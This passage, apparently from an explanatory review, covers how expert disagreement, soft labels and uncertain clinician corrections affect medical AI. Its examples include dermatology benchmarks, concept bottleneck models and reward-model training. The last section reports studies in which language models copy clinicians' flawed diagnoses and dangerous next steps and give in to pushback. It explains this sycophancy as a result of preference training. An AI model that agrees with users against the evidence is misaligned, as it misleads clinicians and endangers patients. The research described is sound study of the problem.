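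Suppose five dermatologists look at a photograph of a dark spot. Three say it is a harmless mole and two say it is melanoma. Under a majority vote, the label is "mole", just as it would be if all five had agreed. A sixth dermatologist or a model that classifies the spot as melanoma then counts as wrong.

The vote also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all dermatologists would call this spot a mole, a random panel of five will vote for melanoma 32% of the time. With a panel of 51, that falls to about 7%, but no hospital can ask 51 dermatologists about every photograph. One advantage of adjudication over voting is that an expert may notice something in the discussion that she had missed. But the final label doesn't show the original split, and groups tend to listen to their most confident members, who may be wrong.

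When the reference answers are this uncertain, even a real expert will score badly, and *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that the expert may look no better than someone labelling at random. If dermatologists split 60 to 40 on every photograph in a test, a typical dermatologist will agree with the majority view 60% of the time, and a coin toss will agree 50% of the time. If they split 95 to 5, the dermatologist will score 95% and the coin toss will still score 50%. After comparing estimated scores on six datasets, the paper recommends grouping cases by how certain the reference answer is. The comparison is most reliable on cases with near-certain answers, but clinicians need the least help with those cases.

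Another approach is to measure a model against how much experts agree with each other. In a leave-one-out comparison, researchers score each dermatologist and the model against that dermatologist's colleagues, so her own vote doesn't count towards the answer she has to match. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this method with three dermatologists. It could use only 78 of the 318 cases that all three had judged gradable, partly because of how the public dataset stores their answers. The dermatologists gave more diagnoses and were less confident on those 78 than on the rest, so the test is probably harder than the full set would have been.

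### Keeping the split

A soft label assigns a probability to each possible answer. For the dark spot, the simplest soft label is the share of votes for each answer, 60% mole and 40% melanoma. A single person can also supply a soft label by stating probabilities, as Collins and colleagues asked people to do for photographs of birds.

Soft labels change what counts as a good prediction. The table shows two models' Brier scores for the dark spot, first against the majority vote and then averaged over the five individual opinions. Lower scores are better.

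| Model's probability of "mole" | Score against the vote | Score against the five opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The nearly certain model scores much better against the vote, but the model that gives 60% scores better against the five individual opinions, and no other probability would improve on that score. Developers who train or select models using voted labels will therefore tend to get one that is overconfident on cases where experts disagree.

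*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measured this effect on about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions, using nine simulated dermatologists per image. After standard recalibration, two models still had ECEs of 18.7% and 17.0%. A method that allowed for ambiguity reduced these to 9.3% and 15.5%, although it also used only the voted labels. The simulation assumed that dermatologists misread every image of a given condition equally often. Real error rates vary much more between images, so the size of the benefit in practice is unclear.

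An annotator model instead assumes that there is one true answer and that each vote is imperfect evidence for it, and it combines the votes with the odds rule from the previous section. If each of the five dermatologists recognises 80% of melanomas and 80% of moles, each vote for melanoma multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4, and each vote for a mole divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, three votes for a mole and two for melanoma give odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of melanoma.

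Now suppose the two who said melanoma are specialists who are right 95% of the time on both conditions, and the other three are right 70% of the time. Each specialist's vote multiplies the odds of melanoma by 19, and each of the others' votes multiplies them by 3/7. The odds become 19² × (3/7)³, or about 28 to 1, so the same three-to-two vote now means a 97% chance of melanoma.

If the true answers are unknown, the model has to estimate the experts' reliability from the votes. It can start with the majority answers, see how often each expert agrees with them, give the more reliable experts more weight, and repeat until the weights settle. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes a similar method, STAPLE, for combining experts' outlines of a lesion. It weights each outline by the expert's estimated sensitivity and specificity. But an expert who is often right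 when the others are wrong will look unreliable. The calculation above also assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. If a blurred photograph misled all three who said "mole", their three votes give little more evidence than one.

### The dermatology case study

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, applied a related method to photographs covering 419 skin conditions. Dermatologists had labelled each photograph with differential diagnoses, which are ranked lists of possible conditions, sometimes with ties. Earlier researchers had turned these lists into one answer by giving a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, adding up the weights for each condition, and keeping only the condition with the highest total.

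Stutz and colleagues kept the experts' uncertainty in the reference answers. For each case, they used the experts' lists to draw 1,000 plausible versions of the conditions' probabilities, and noted which condition came first in each version. If the same condition comes first in 60% of the versions, the certainty of the reference answer is 0.6, and if it always comes first, the certainty is 1. They then scored a model by how often its top three predictions included the leading condition. How widely the versions vary depends on how much one trusts the annotators. They had no good way to estimate this, so they repeated the analysis at several levels of trust.

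In one case, six dermatologists assessed a lesion, and the two leading candidates were haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) and melanoma. Five of the six listed melanoma. Model A's top three diagnoses included haemangioma but not melanoma, while model B's included both. If the answer key said "haemangioma", both models would be right. Under the new scoring, model B gets 100% or 99% and model A gets 70% or 52%, depending on which of two statistical methods is used.

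In at least a quarter of the dataset's cases, the leading condition was markedly uncertain. Scoring against a single answer typically overestimated accuracy. Even with trust fixed at a medium level, a model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the answer key. A developer who picks a model because it scored two points higher than another may therefore be relying on luck in how the experts' opinions were turned into an answer key.

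The ranking of the four models also changed when Stutz and colleagues required a model to match the experts' top two or three conditions instead of just including the first. Accuracy was much lower on this stricter test. The models' second and third suggestions were often poor, which could alarm a patient who reads the whole list.

Sorting conditions into low, medium and high risk removed only part of the uncertainty. For most cases, the experts' lists supported more than one risk level, so "accuracy on high-risk cases", which developers like to report, has no single value. Prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, have a similar problem. Stutz (2023) reports in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that sets calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when checked against the experts'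 annotations.

### Ambiguity or error

The minority view, treated so far as worth keeping, may be wrong. If two of the five dermatologists misread a plain mole, a label of 40% melanoma preserves their mistake and rewards a model for making it too. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to pick out suspicious entries in six sets of skin images and had several dermatologists check them. They found label errors, irrelevant images and near-duplicates that earlier checks had missed. Wrong labels of this kind should be corrected.

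Stutz and colleagues separate annotation uncertainty from inherent uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from mistakes, inexperience or a clumsy labelling tool. Using more annotators or training them better reduces it, but doesn't reduce inherent uncertainty, which comes from what the image doesn't show, such as the patch of lung hidden behind the heart.

With five or six experts per image, the votes alone cannot show whether a three-to-two split arose because the spot is truly ambiguous or because two people were careless. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness too, because it uses only the annotations and not the image. It will treat an ambiguous case as clear if the experts happened to agree.

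They therefore showed some of the most uncertain cases to two dermatologists and asked why the annotators had disagreed. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreements to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few to mistakes. This supports keeping the disagreement, at least in this dataset, but the exercise was informal, and the dermatologists may have been inclined to excuse their colleagues. Each discussion also took considerable time, so a hospital could review only the cases with the least certain answers this way.

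## What happens when a clinician's uncertain correction is fed into a model

When a radiologist corrects a concept bottleneck model, the two-step model described in the first section, the model uses her entry for each finding to calculate the diagnosis, so a doubtful entry changes the diagnosis by a definite amount. Most researchers have tested these models with corrections that are always right. The few who dropped that assumption found that doubtful or mistaken corrections give much less benefit, and sometimes leave the model less accurate than it would be without them.

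### From image to findings to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on knee X-rays and bird photographs. For the knees, the first part of the model, g, predicts ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part, f, turns those findings into an arthritis grade. The findings are the "bottleneck" because f receives only them, not the image.

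Developers can train g and f in three ways, and the choice affects how f responds to a correction. In independent training, f learns from the true findings, so its input for a yes-or-no finding is always 0 or 1 during training. In sequential training, f learns from g's output and can adapt to g's mistakes. In joint training, g and f learn together, and the "findings" can depart from their strict meaning if that improves the diagnosis.

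The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, in these tests. On the knees, the typical error in the grade was 0.42 for the jointly trained model and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the jointly trained model got 19.9% of photographs wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. When Koh and colleagues corrected some of the model's wrong findings, its accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

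Concept embedding models, a later variant, represent each finding with several numbers instead of one. The extra numbers can carry information that the list of findings leaves out. The person making the correction still enters a single probability per finding.

### What an entry of 70% does

Take a small model that estimates the chance of a disease from two findings, a lesion (c1) and fluid in the lung (c2):

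score = −2 + 3·c1 + 2·c2

probability of disease = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability. For one film, g outputs 0.3 for the lesion and 0.6 for the fluid. The score is −2 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 0.1, and the probability of disease is 52%. The radiologist looks at the film and is 70% sure there is a lesion.

| How the system handles her 70% | Probability of disease |
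|---|---|
| Ignores it and keeps the model's 0.3 | 52% |
| Makes her choose yes or no, and she says yes | 90% |
| Accepts 0.7 in place of 0.3 | 79% |
| Averages the results for "lesion" and "no lesion" | 72% |

The last row treats her doubt as uncertainty about whether there is a lesion. The model gives 90% if there is one and 31% if there isn't. She is 70% confident that there is, so the answer is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 31% = 72%. (Averaging over the fluid as well, assuming the two findings are unrelated, gives 71%.) Entering 0.7 gives a different result because f then calculates the diagnosis for a patient with seven-tenths of a lesion, and since the logistic function is curved, that isn't the average of the two predictions. Letting her enter a probability is much better than forcing a yes, but it doesn't handle her doubt correctly by itself.

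With sequential training, 79% might be the right answer for some films, because f has learned how often patients have the disease when g gives a lesion 0.7. But the radiologist may give 0.7 to different films from g, and the disease may be more or less common among those. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint classifiers also feed f the logarithm of the odds. A certain "yes" is infinite on that scale, so the designer has to choose some large number to stand in for it.

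Replacing the value also discards the model's estimate of 0.3, which can do harm unless the radiologist has already taken that estimate into account or is much better than g at spotting lesions. The bird models of Koh and colleagues were wrong on only about 3% of findings, so a person who is wrong on 20% and corrects findings at random would add more errors than she removed.

### Simulated doubt in digits and chest X-rays

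Collins and colleagues began with a task in which they could control the doubt exactly. They built UMNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits. Each example contains ten small images, each a zero or a one, which serve as the findings, and the model has to count the ones. A setting called δ determines how doubtful the labels are. The label for a one is a random number between 1 − δ and 1, and the label for a zero is a random number between 0 and δ. They also blended each image with an image of the opposite digit to match its label, so a label of 0.8 goes with an image that is 80% one and 20% zero.

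When models had trained only on fully certain labels, the benefit of correcting them dropped significantly even if the corrections were only slightly uncertain. This happened with both bottleneck and embedding models, and the drop became steeper as δ rose. One reason may be that these models treat a less certain label as a smaller number. If all ten digits are ones and each has a label of 0.8, a model that adds up its inputs will answer 8 instead of 10.

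Training on uncertain labels recovered much of the benefit, particularly when the uncertainty in training differed from the uncertainty in use. But training on very soft labels made the models worse.

UMNIST simulates an unusual kind of doubt. When δ is below 0.5, every label falls on the correct side of 0.5, so the simulated person is underconfident but never wrong. A model can learn to read her 0.8 as a 1, which may account for some of the gain from training. At δ = 0.6, where the embedding models did especially badly, one label in six falls on the wrong side, so that result reflects both doubt and error.

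Collins and colleagues also trained the models with labels for only half of the digits. Correcting the findings then reduced the bottleneck model's accuracy, and uncertain corrections reduced it further. The embedding models were safer to correct. Hospitals will often have incomplete labels too, since nobody can list every finding that matters to a diagnosis.

In the chest X-ray experiments, the researchers had models predict the CheXpert label "No Finding" from the dataset's other 13 labels. Corrections again helped less when they included simulated doubt, and training on doubtful labels again helped. The researchers also tested the dataset's own "uncertain" marks, which make up about 5% of its annotations. Entering an uncertain finding as 0 gave the worst results, because the model could no longer distinguish "uncertain" from "absent". Entering any other value improved the predictions.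 Varying the value used in training made little difference, partly because the marks are rare.

### What "probably" means

The best-known dataset for concept models is CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species of birds. Its original annotators described features such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These labels must be converted to numbers before a model can use them, but nobody knows what number the annotators meant by "probably".

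Collins and colleagues tried several ways of turning an uncertain correction into a number, and the choice sometimes greatly changed the corrected model's accuracy. The small disease model shows how this can happen. If a radiologist describes a film as "probably a lesion", the model's probability of disease is 73% when that phrase counts as 0.6 and 87% when it counts as 0.9.

A single word also doesn't show which possibilities the person is considering. Someone may be sure that a beak isn't rounded, but unsure whether to call it dagger-shaped or pointed. The researchers call this narrow doubt, and the right entry might be 70% dagger, 30% pointed and 0% rounded. Under broad doubt, every shape remains possible. Assuming that doubt was broad could badly damage the corrections, probably because it made the annotators seem less sure than they were. A radiologist's "probably" is ambiguous in the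 same way, because she may be unsure whether a shadow is a tumour or an infection but quite certain that it isn't a fracture.

Corrections worked much better when they came from the pooled labels for a species instead of one person's labels for one photograph. Pooling removes noise, but I suspect it also makes the test too easy. Koh and colleagues used a version of this pooling when they cleaned the CUB labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, including one whose wings are out of sight. A correction taken from such a label describes the typical crow, so it gives a clue to the species that may not be in the photograph. The medical equivalent would be using the patient's final diagnosis to fill in a hidden finding. The knee dataset doesn't have this problem, because its findings can differ between X-rays with the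 same grade.

### Asking people for their probabilities

Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic so that they would not have to guess what people meant. A person ticks the options she considers plausible and drags a bar for each to show its probability. The researchers recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and each person described two bird photographs on all 28 groups of features. They released the resulting 4,984 soft annotations as a dataset called CUB-S. The models had got about half of the photographs wrong. No clinicians took part, and the participants were not chosen for knowing about birds, so CUB-S shows how a general group of people, rather than doctors, expresses doubt.

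Most participants were reasonably well calibrated by expected calibration error, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The average error understates how wrong participants were, because it includes the options they correctly ruled out. Suppose a participant rates 15 possible wing colours. She correctly gives 12 of them 0% and is off by 30 points on each of the other three, so her average error is only 6 points.

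Participants tended to give too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones. Many seem to have saved effort by ticking only a few options, which left the rest at zero, and by rounding a likely option up to 100%. The values 0, 50 and 100 were especially common, and the interface's bar started at 50. The comparison treated the average of the original CUB labels for each species as correct, so some of the apparent error may reflect real differences between an individual bird and its species average.

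The models performed poorly when the researchers used these annotations as corrections. *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge news article about the work, says that performance fell rapidly "when machines were replaced with humans". More precisely, the participants' answers replaced the dataset's own labels as the source of corrections. Models trained on the uncertain labels from the original CUB did somewhat better, but this training did not solve the problem.

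The order of the corrections mattered a great deal. The researchers tested an idealised rule, Skyline, which is given the right species and the answer the person would give about each feature, and always picks the most helpful correction next. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few corrections, then fell towards the end, when only harmful ones remained. Some of these changed a right answer to a wrong one. The colour of the bird's upper parts was often among the last features picked. So even with Skyline choosing the order, a system that accepted every correction from these people would do worse than one that stopped asking early.

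### Wrong labels in training, wrong corrections in use

People also label the findings these models learn from. To study the effect of wrong labels, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a share of the yes-or-no labels at random, trained models on the result, and then corrected the findings with the true values.

| Training labels flipped | Findings the model gets right | Species right, no correction | Species right, every finding corrected |
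|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

A five-point fall in the accuracy of the findings lowered species accuracy by 24 points, because the final step combines 112 findings and small errors add up. In the bottom row, even a person who corrected every finding perfectly could not raise the model to the accuracy the clean model had without help, because f had also learned the wrong weights.

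Noisy labels reduced accuracy on some features more than others. About 23% of the features lost more accuracy than average, and at the highest noise level the model was right on those only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. Rarity may partly explain this. Suppose 5 in 100 birds have a feature and 20% of the labels for that feature are flipped. Then 23 birds will have the label "present", but only 4 of them will have the feature. The features that lost more accuracy than average also tended to matter most to the model's answer. For 189 of the 200 species, they included all five of the most influential features.

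Park and colleagues also made wrong corrections on purpose. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few wrong corrections, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more from even slight errors. A hospital whose training labels came from hurried readers would therefore have a model that needs correcting more often and loses more accuracy when a correction is wrong. Random flips are only a crude imitation of human error. The researchers' account of which features suffer still held when they repeated the analysis with errors in the findings tied to errors in the species label, but real readers also make the same mistakes as each other on difficult images.

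### A simulated expert who is right 80% of the time

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared perfect and imperfect corrections. They generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot, which differ in body parts such as feet and knees. The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, so they knew which findings mattered. Corrections came from the true values, from a simulated expert who is right about each body part 80% of the time, or from a language model that looked at the picture. The results below are for the standard bottleneck model when it had the right list of findings.

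| Corrections allowed per robot | Always right | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| No limit | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

An ordinary network without a bottleneck reached 88%. With perfect corrections, the bottleneck model did clearly better. With corrections from an expert who was right 80% of the time, it roughly matched the ordinary network after one correction and fell behind after more. This is probably because the model could hardly detect knees, so the expert was a big improvement on that finding but not on findings the model already detected well.

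Three newer architectures did worse with the same expert. On average across the three limits, her corrections raised the accuracy of a concept embedding model by 0.6 points and lowered the accuracy of the other two by 2.6 and 3.5 points. Developers who tested only with perfect corrections would have missed most of this.

The simulated expert and the language model were about equally accurate, at roughly 80% of findings, but the expert recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the knees, where the bottleneck model needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for the knees alone, the gains swapped too. A clinician's average accuracy on findings is therefore a poor guide to the value of her corrections. Their value depends on how accurate she is on the findings that the model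 gets wrong, much like her v in the earlier formula for team accuracy.

Some errors were impossible for anyone to correct. In one version, the training data included only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the list of findings named only those six. Robots with one of the missing kinds made up 40% of the test. Even after every finding on the list was corrected perfectly, the model was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others. Similarly, a radiologist can't give the model a finding that isn't on the form.

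A mistaken rule can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. Developers sometimes build expert knowledge into f, for instance by requiring that a finding never count against a diagnosis. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong rule of this kind on the knee model, which stopped it from relying on a finding it could not detect. This made the model more accurate before correction, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have approved the rule. But correcting every finding now added only one or two points, instead of about eight.

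The benchmark uses cartoon robots, and the researchers offer it for diagnosing faults, not for predicting accuracy in practice. Its simulated expert also makes mistakes at random and never indicates uncertainty.

### When correct corrections do harm

A correction can reduce a model's accuracy even if the correction is right. In another part of the robot benchmark, software labelled the findings automatically. The standard bottleneck model trained on these labels was right 71.9% of the time without correction, 60.8% with at most one true correction per robot, and 53.6% with no limit. The researchers then rounded the model's own probabilities to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although rounding changed none of the answers.

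Leakage explains this. The difference between a probability of 0.62 and 0.71 for one finding can carry information about something else in the image, and f learns to use it. Replacing the probability with 0 or 1 erases that information.

Something similar may happen in medicine. Bunnell (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, tested a model that predicts the standard BI-RADS findings and then the chance of cancer. The simplest version had an AUC of 0.863 without correction, 0.839 under a maximal correction strategy, and 0.885 under a minimal one. The confidence intervals overlap, but AUC fell for every version tested with maximal correction. Bunnell suggests this was because the cancer classifier had trained on the model's soft predictions, so a full set of certain values was unlike its training data.

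This complicates the advice to train on uncertain labels. Training only on soft values may make a model perform poorly when a clinician is confident, just as training only on fully certain values makes it perform poorly when a clinician is unsure. Developers would presumably have to train on a mixture that resembles what their users enter, which requires knowing how those users express doubt.

Recent medical papers mostly still assume an ideal clinician. *NeRD* (2026) describes a skin lesion model whose overall diagnostic accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8% after an average of 2.26 findings per case were corrected in 73 cases. The researchers used the true labels as corrections and applied them only where the model's diagnosis was wrong, so no correction could make a correct diagnosis wrong. The paper compares this to clinicians reviewing flagged, high-risk cases, but in a clinic nobody knows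 in advance which diagnoses are wrong.

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong findings with true labels raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses. The paper calls this an oracle analysis because it assumes that someone knows which findings are wrong. It leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

### Which finding to ask about

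Collins and colleagues end with three open problems: whether people are unsure about the same things as the model, what to do about people whose confidence is inaccurate, and how to collect probabilities without taking too much of anyone's time.

Researchers usually address the overlap by choosing which finding to ask about. The simplest rule is to choose the finding with the least certain prediction. Park and colleagues tested this with 20% of the training labels flipped. Correcting the five least certain findings per bird raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five at random raised it to 56.2%. They improved the result further with a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. The corrections were always right in these tests.

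Another rule is to ask about the finding that could change the diagnosis most. The two rules can disagree. In the disease model, the fluid (0.6) is less certain than the lesion (0.3), but a definite answer about the lesion would move the diagnosis to 90% or 31%, while one about the fluid would move it only to 71% or 25%. The rule in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) ranks findings by how much correcting each would help the model reach the right diagnosis. This produces a very short list of corrections, but the calculation uses the true diagnosis, so it is more useful for examining a model's mistakes afterwards than for guiding a clinician who doesn't yet know it.

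None of these rules accounts for whether the person knows the answer. If the possible lesion is hidden behind the heart, the model will be uncertain whether it is there and the diagnosis will depend on the answer, but the radiologist can only guess.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore train the model to learn when a person is worth asking. For each finding, g can answer "present", answer "absent" or pass the question to a human. Passing it has a cost, λ, and the training penalises wrong answers from either party. The best policy under that penalty is to ask when

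chance the model is wrong > λ + chance the person is wrong

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a lesion, the radiologist has a 20% chance, and λ is 0.05. The system should ask the radiologist, because 0.30 is more than 0.20 + 0.05. If the lesion is behind the heart, where she is wrong 35% of the time, the system should use the model's answer, because 0.30 is less than 0.35 + 0.05.

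Pugnana and colleagues tested this on CUB with simulated people whose errors reflected the original annotators' doubt. Passing findings to these people did not improve species identification. This is discouraging, but a good rule should also give this result when the people know little that the model doesn't. In one example, the model passed on only 5 of 112 features of a sparrow. These were hard to judge because grass partly covered the bird's underparts and its back was barely visible, and the person got some of them wrong. The model and the person found the same features difficult, which is the first of the open problems.

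The method also needs a record of the person's answers to learn from. It assumes a single expert, so a hospital with 30 radiologists would need some information about how each of them answers. It treats findings as unrelated, and it counts a question about one finding as equally burdensome as a question about the whole diagnosis.

### Recalibrating a person from a few answers

If a radiologist is right only 75% of the time when she reports 90% confidence, the system could use 75% instead. Collins and colleagues suggest learning such adjustments for each person from a small number of their answers as they work, but they did not test the idea.

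Ten answers are too few to estimate one radiologist's accuracy reliably, so a practical method would also have to use her colleagues' records. Suppose that "probably" has been right 80% of the time in her department, and that she is new and is right on 5 of her first 10 "probably" answers. If the system counts the department's record as 20 earlier answers of hers, its estimate is (16 + 5) / (20 + 10) = 70%. If she is right on 50 of her first 100, the estimate falls to (16 + 50) / (20 + 100) = 55%, which mostly reflects her own record. The choice of 20 depends on a judgement about how much radiologists differ, and the CUB-S participants differed a lot.

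Correcting some errors may not require data on each person. If nearly everyone rounds high probabilities up to 100%, the system can lower every 100% entry slightly. Collins and colleagues also suggest that the interface could teach people to be better calibrated.

Recalibration needs a reliable answer for each finding, and it cannot help if a radiologist says "70%" about everything. An adjustment learned from her unaided readings may also be wrong once she has seen the model's output, since AI advice changed people's confidence in several of the studies described earlier. Collins and colleagues still argue that poor calibration is no reason to stop asking for probabilities, because making someone claim certainty she doesn't have may be worse.

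### The cost of asking

People take substantially longer to give probabilities than to pick one answer. Describing every CUB photograph once, as the 89 participants did, would take about 330,000 annotations, 66 times as many as CUB-S contains. Collins and colleagues therefore want quicker ways to ask people how uncertain they are, and better simulations of human uncertainty for training. Those simulations would have to be accurate, because the results in their own experiments changed so much with the form of the uncertainty.

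In use, each question also takes a clinician's time. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this trade-off with a task in which a model checks Sudoku boards and a person verifies individual rows, columns or blocks when the model's prediction is uncertain. They defined the work saved as the share of boards the model handles minus the share of items the person checks. For one architecture, allowing up to three checks per uncertain board raised the work saved from 53% to 67%. With no limit, it was 58%, because the extra checks settled few of the remaining boards.

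A less demanding option is to let the clinician mark a finding as unreliable without supplying a better value. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a model that keeps a separate measure of uncertainty for each finding. The researchers reversed some of the model's findings, then marked the wrong findings as uncertain and the right ones as certain. This improved both the refined findings and the final answers on two image datasets and one synthetic one, even though the reversed findings were left uncorrected. A radiologist might do the same with a single click on "don't rely on this". However, the marks in the experiment were always correct, and a radiologist who marked a correct finding as unreliable would cause the model to discount good evidence.

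## How clinicians' mistakes steer the answers of language models

When a radiologist wrongly corrects a concept bottleneck model, she changes one labelled number, and anyone can look up which one. A language model instead receives her opinion in the same text as the blood pressure and test results, and all of that text shapes the answer.

Suppose an emergency doctor sees a 58-year-old man with chest pain and suspects acid reflux. If she is wrong, her mistake can reach the model in several ways. Her summary may mention the heavy meal he ate but leave out that the pain spread to his back, which can be a sign of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. She may ask a leading question, such as "Which drug works best for this reflux?", which treats the diagnosis as settled. She may state her working diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. Even if she never mentions reflux, it may already be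 in last month's notes, which the model reads with the rest of the record.

### Why a model may agree with its user

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r, so that

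chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose that 55% of the time, people with a mistaken belief choose a wrong answer that agrees with them over a right answer that contradicts them. The wrong answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and training pushes the model towards it. The result is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

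In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the models' tendency to agree to training of this kind, which developers have tuned for consumer products. They did not test that explanation, and it is probably incomplete. Doctors are often right, so a doctor's working diagnosis is also evidence, and a model that ignored it would discard useful information. The problem arises when a model moves as readily towards a bad opinion as towards a good one.

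Lopez and colleagues measured content steering, their term for a clinician's own diagnoses and plans appearing in a model's answer more often than they would have if she had not mentioned them. The model presents the answer as independent analysis. This makes the effect harder to notice and discount than an open "You're right", because the clinician can't easily tell whether an item came from the patient's results or from her own message.

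### Good lists and bad lists

The experiment used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Lopez and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen, some with several amounts of reasoning, for a total of 21 settings. Each model had to list three to seven possible diagnoses and recommend next steps, first from the case description alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then with a flawed version of that list. The researchers instructed the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they repeated every condition 20 times per case.

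The expert list came from the published discussion and included the correct diagnosis. To make the flawed version, the researchers deleted that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The model was therefore given a reasonable list that lacked the correct answer, which is a milder test than giving it a confident wrong diagnosis.

The expert list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis in every setting, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The flawed list lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings. With the flawed list, GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. More reasoning reduced the loss for GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no reasoning and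 between 1.7 and 4.4 at the higher reasoning settings.

Some of the models may have seen these published cases in training. That would have made them more likely to keep the right diagnosis, so the true losses could be larger.

Models also repeated the dangerous next steps. Clinicians graded 246 of them by the harm they could do, and the published percentages imply that 27 fell in the worst category, steps that could cause or hasten the patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 21 of the 27 in at least one of its 20 answers, GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 7, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 3.

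These counts overstate the clinician's influence. A step that appears in one answer out of 20 counts as repeated, although a doctor who asked once would probably not see it. Some models would also have proposed some of the steps on their own. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its overall overlap with the bad advice was only about half a percentage point higher than when it worked alone. For GPT-4o, the overlap rose by 34 points.

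### When physician input helps

*Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians first wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. When the researchers pooled those lists and gave them to the models, the models more often ranked the correct diagnosis first and more often included it somewhere in their lists. A single physician's list, given to one model, sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

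The two studies' results are consistent if we consider how often the input contains the right diagnosis. If each of five physicians has a 40% chance of listing it and their misses are independent, at least one will list it in 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of cases. Physicians' misses do overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a pooled list will still resemble the other experiment's expert list far more than its flawed one, while a single physician's list could resemble either.

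The averages from Lopez and colleagues give a rough break-even point. If a share q of clinicians' lists contain the right diagnosis, the average change in the model's inclusion rate is

20.4·q − 5.4·(1 − q)

which is positive whenever q is above 21%. Most doctors would clear that bar on most cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, physicians neither listed the final diagnosis nor proposed the steps needed to reach it in only 25 of 92 submissions.

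But a higher score for the model does not necessarily benefit the patient. The 20.4-point gain comes from cases in which the doctor had already listed the right diagnosis, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of it is the model copying her list. The model's score falls when the right diagnosis is missing from her list, which is when she most needs the model to supply it. For a hospital that wants the model to catch missed diagnoses, that loss of 5.4 points (29.8 for GPT-4o) matters more than the gain. This objection applies less to pooled input, because picking the right diagnosis out of several doctors' suggestions is useful work that none of those doctors had done.

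### Arguing with the model

Doctors also argue with models that disagree with them. Lopez and colleagues took conversations in which the model's list of diagnoses included the correct one and asked the model to choose a final diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

GPT-4o gave in almost every time in both situations. GPT-5 with extended reasoning seldom gave in, even when the clinician was right. The left half of this table shows the measured rates. The right half shows how often, at those rates, the model would end up with the correct diagnosis in 100 hypothetical disputes where either the clinician or the model is right.

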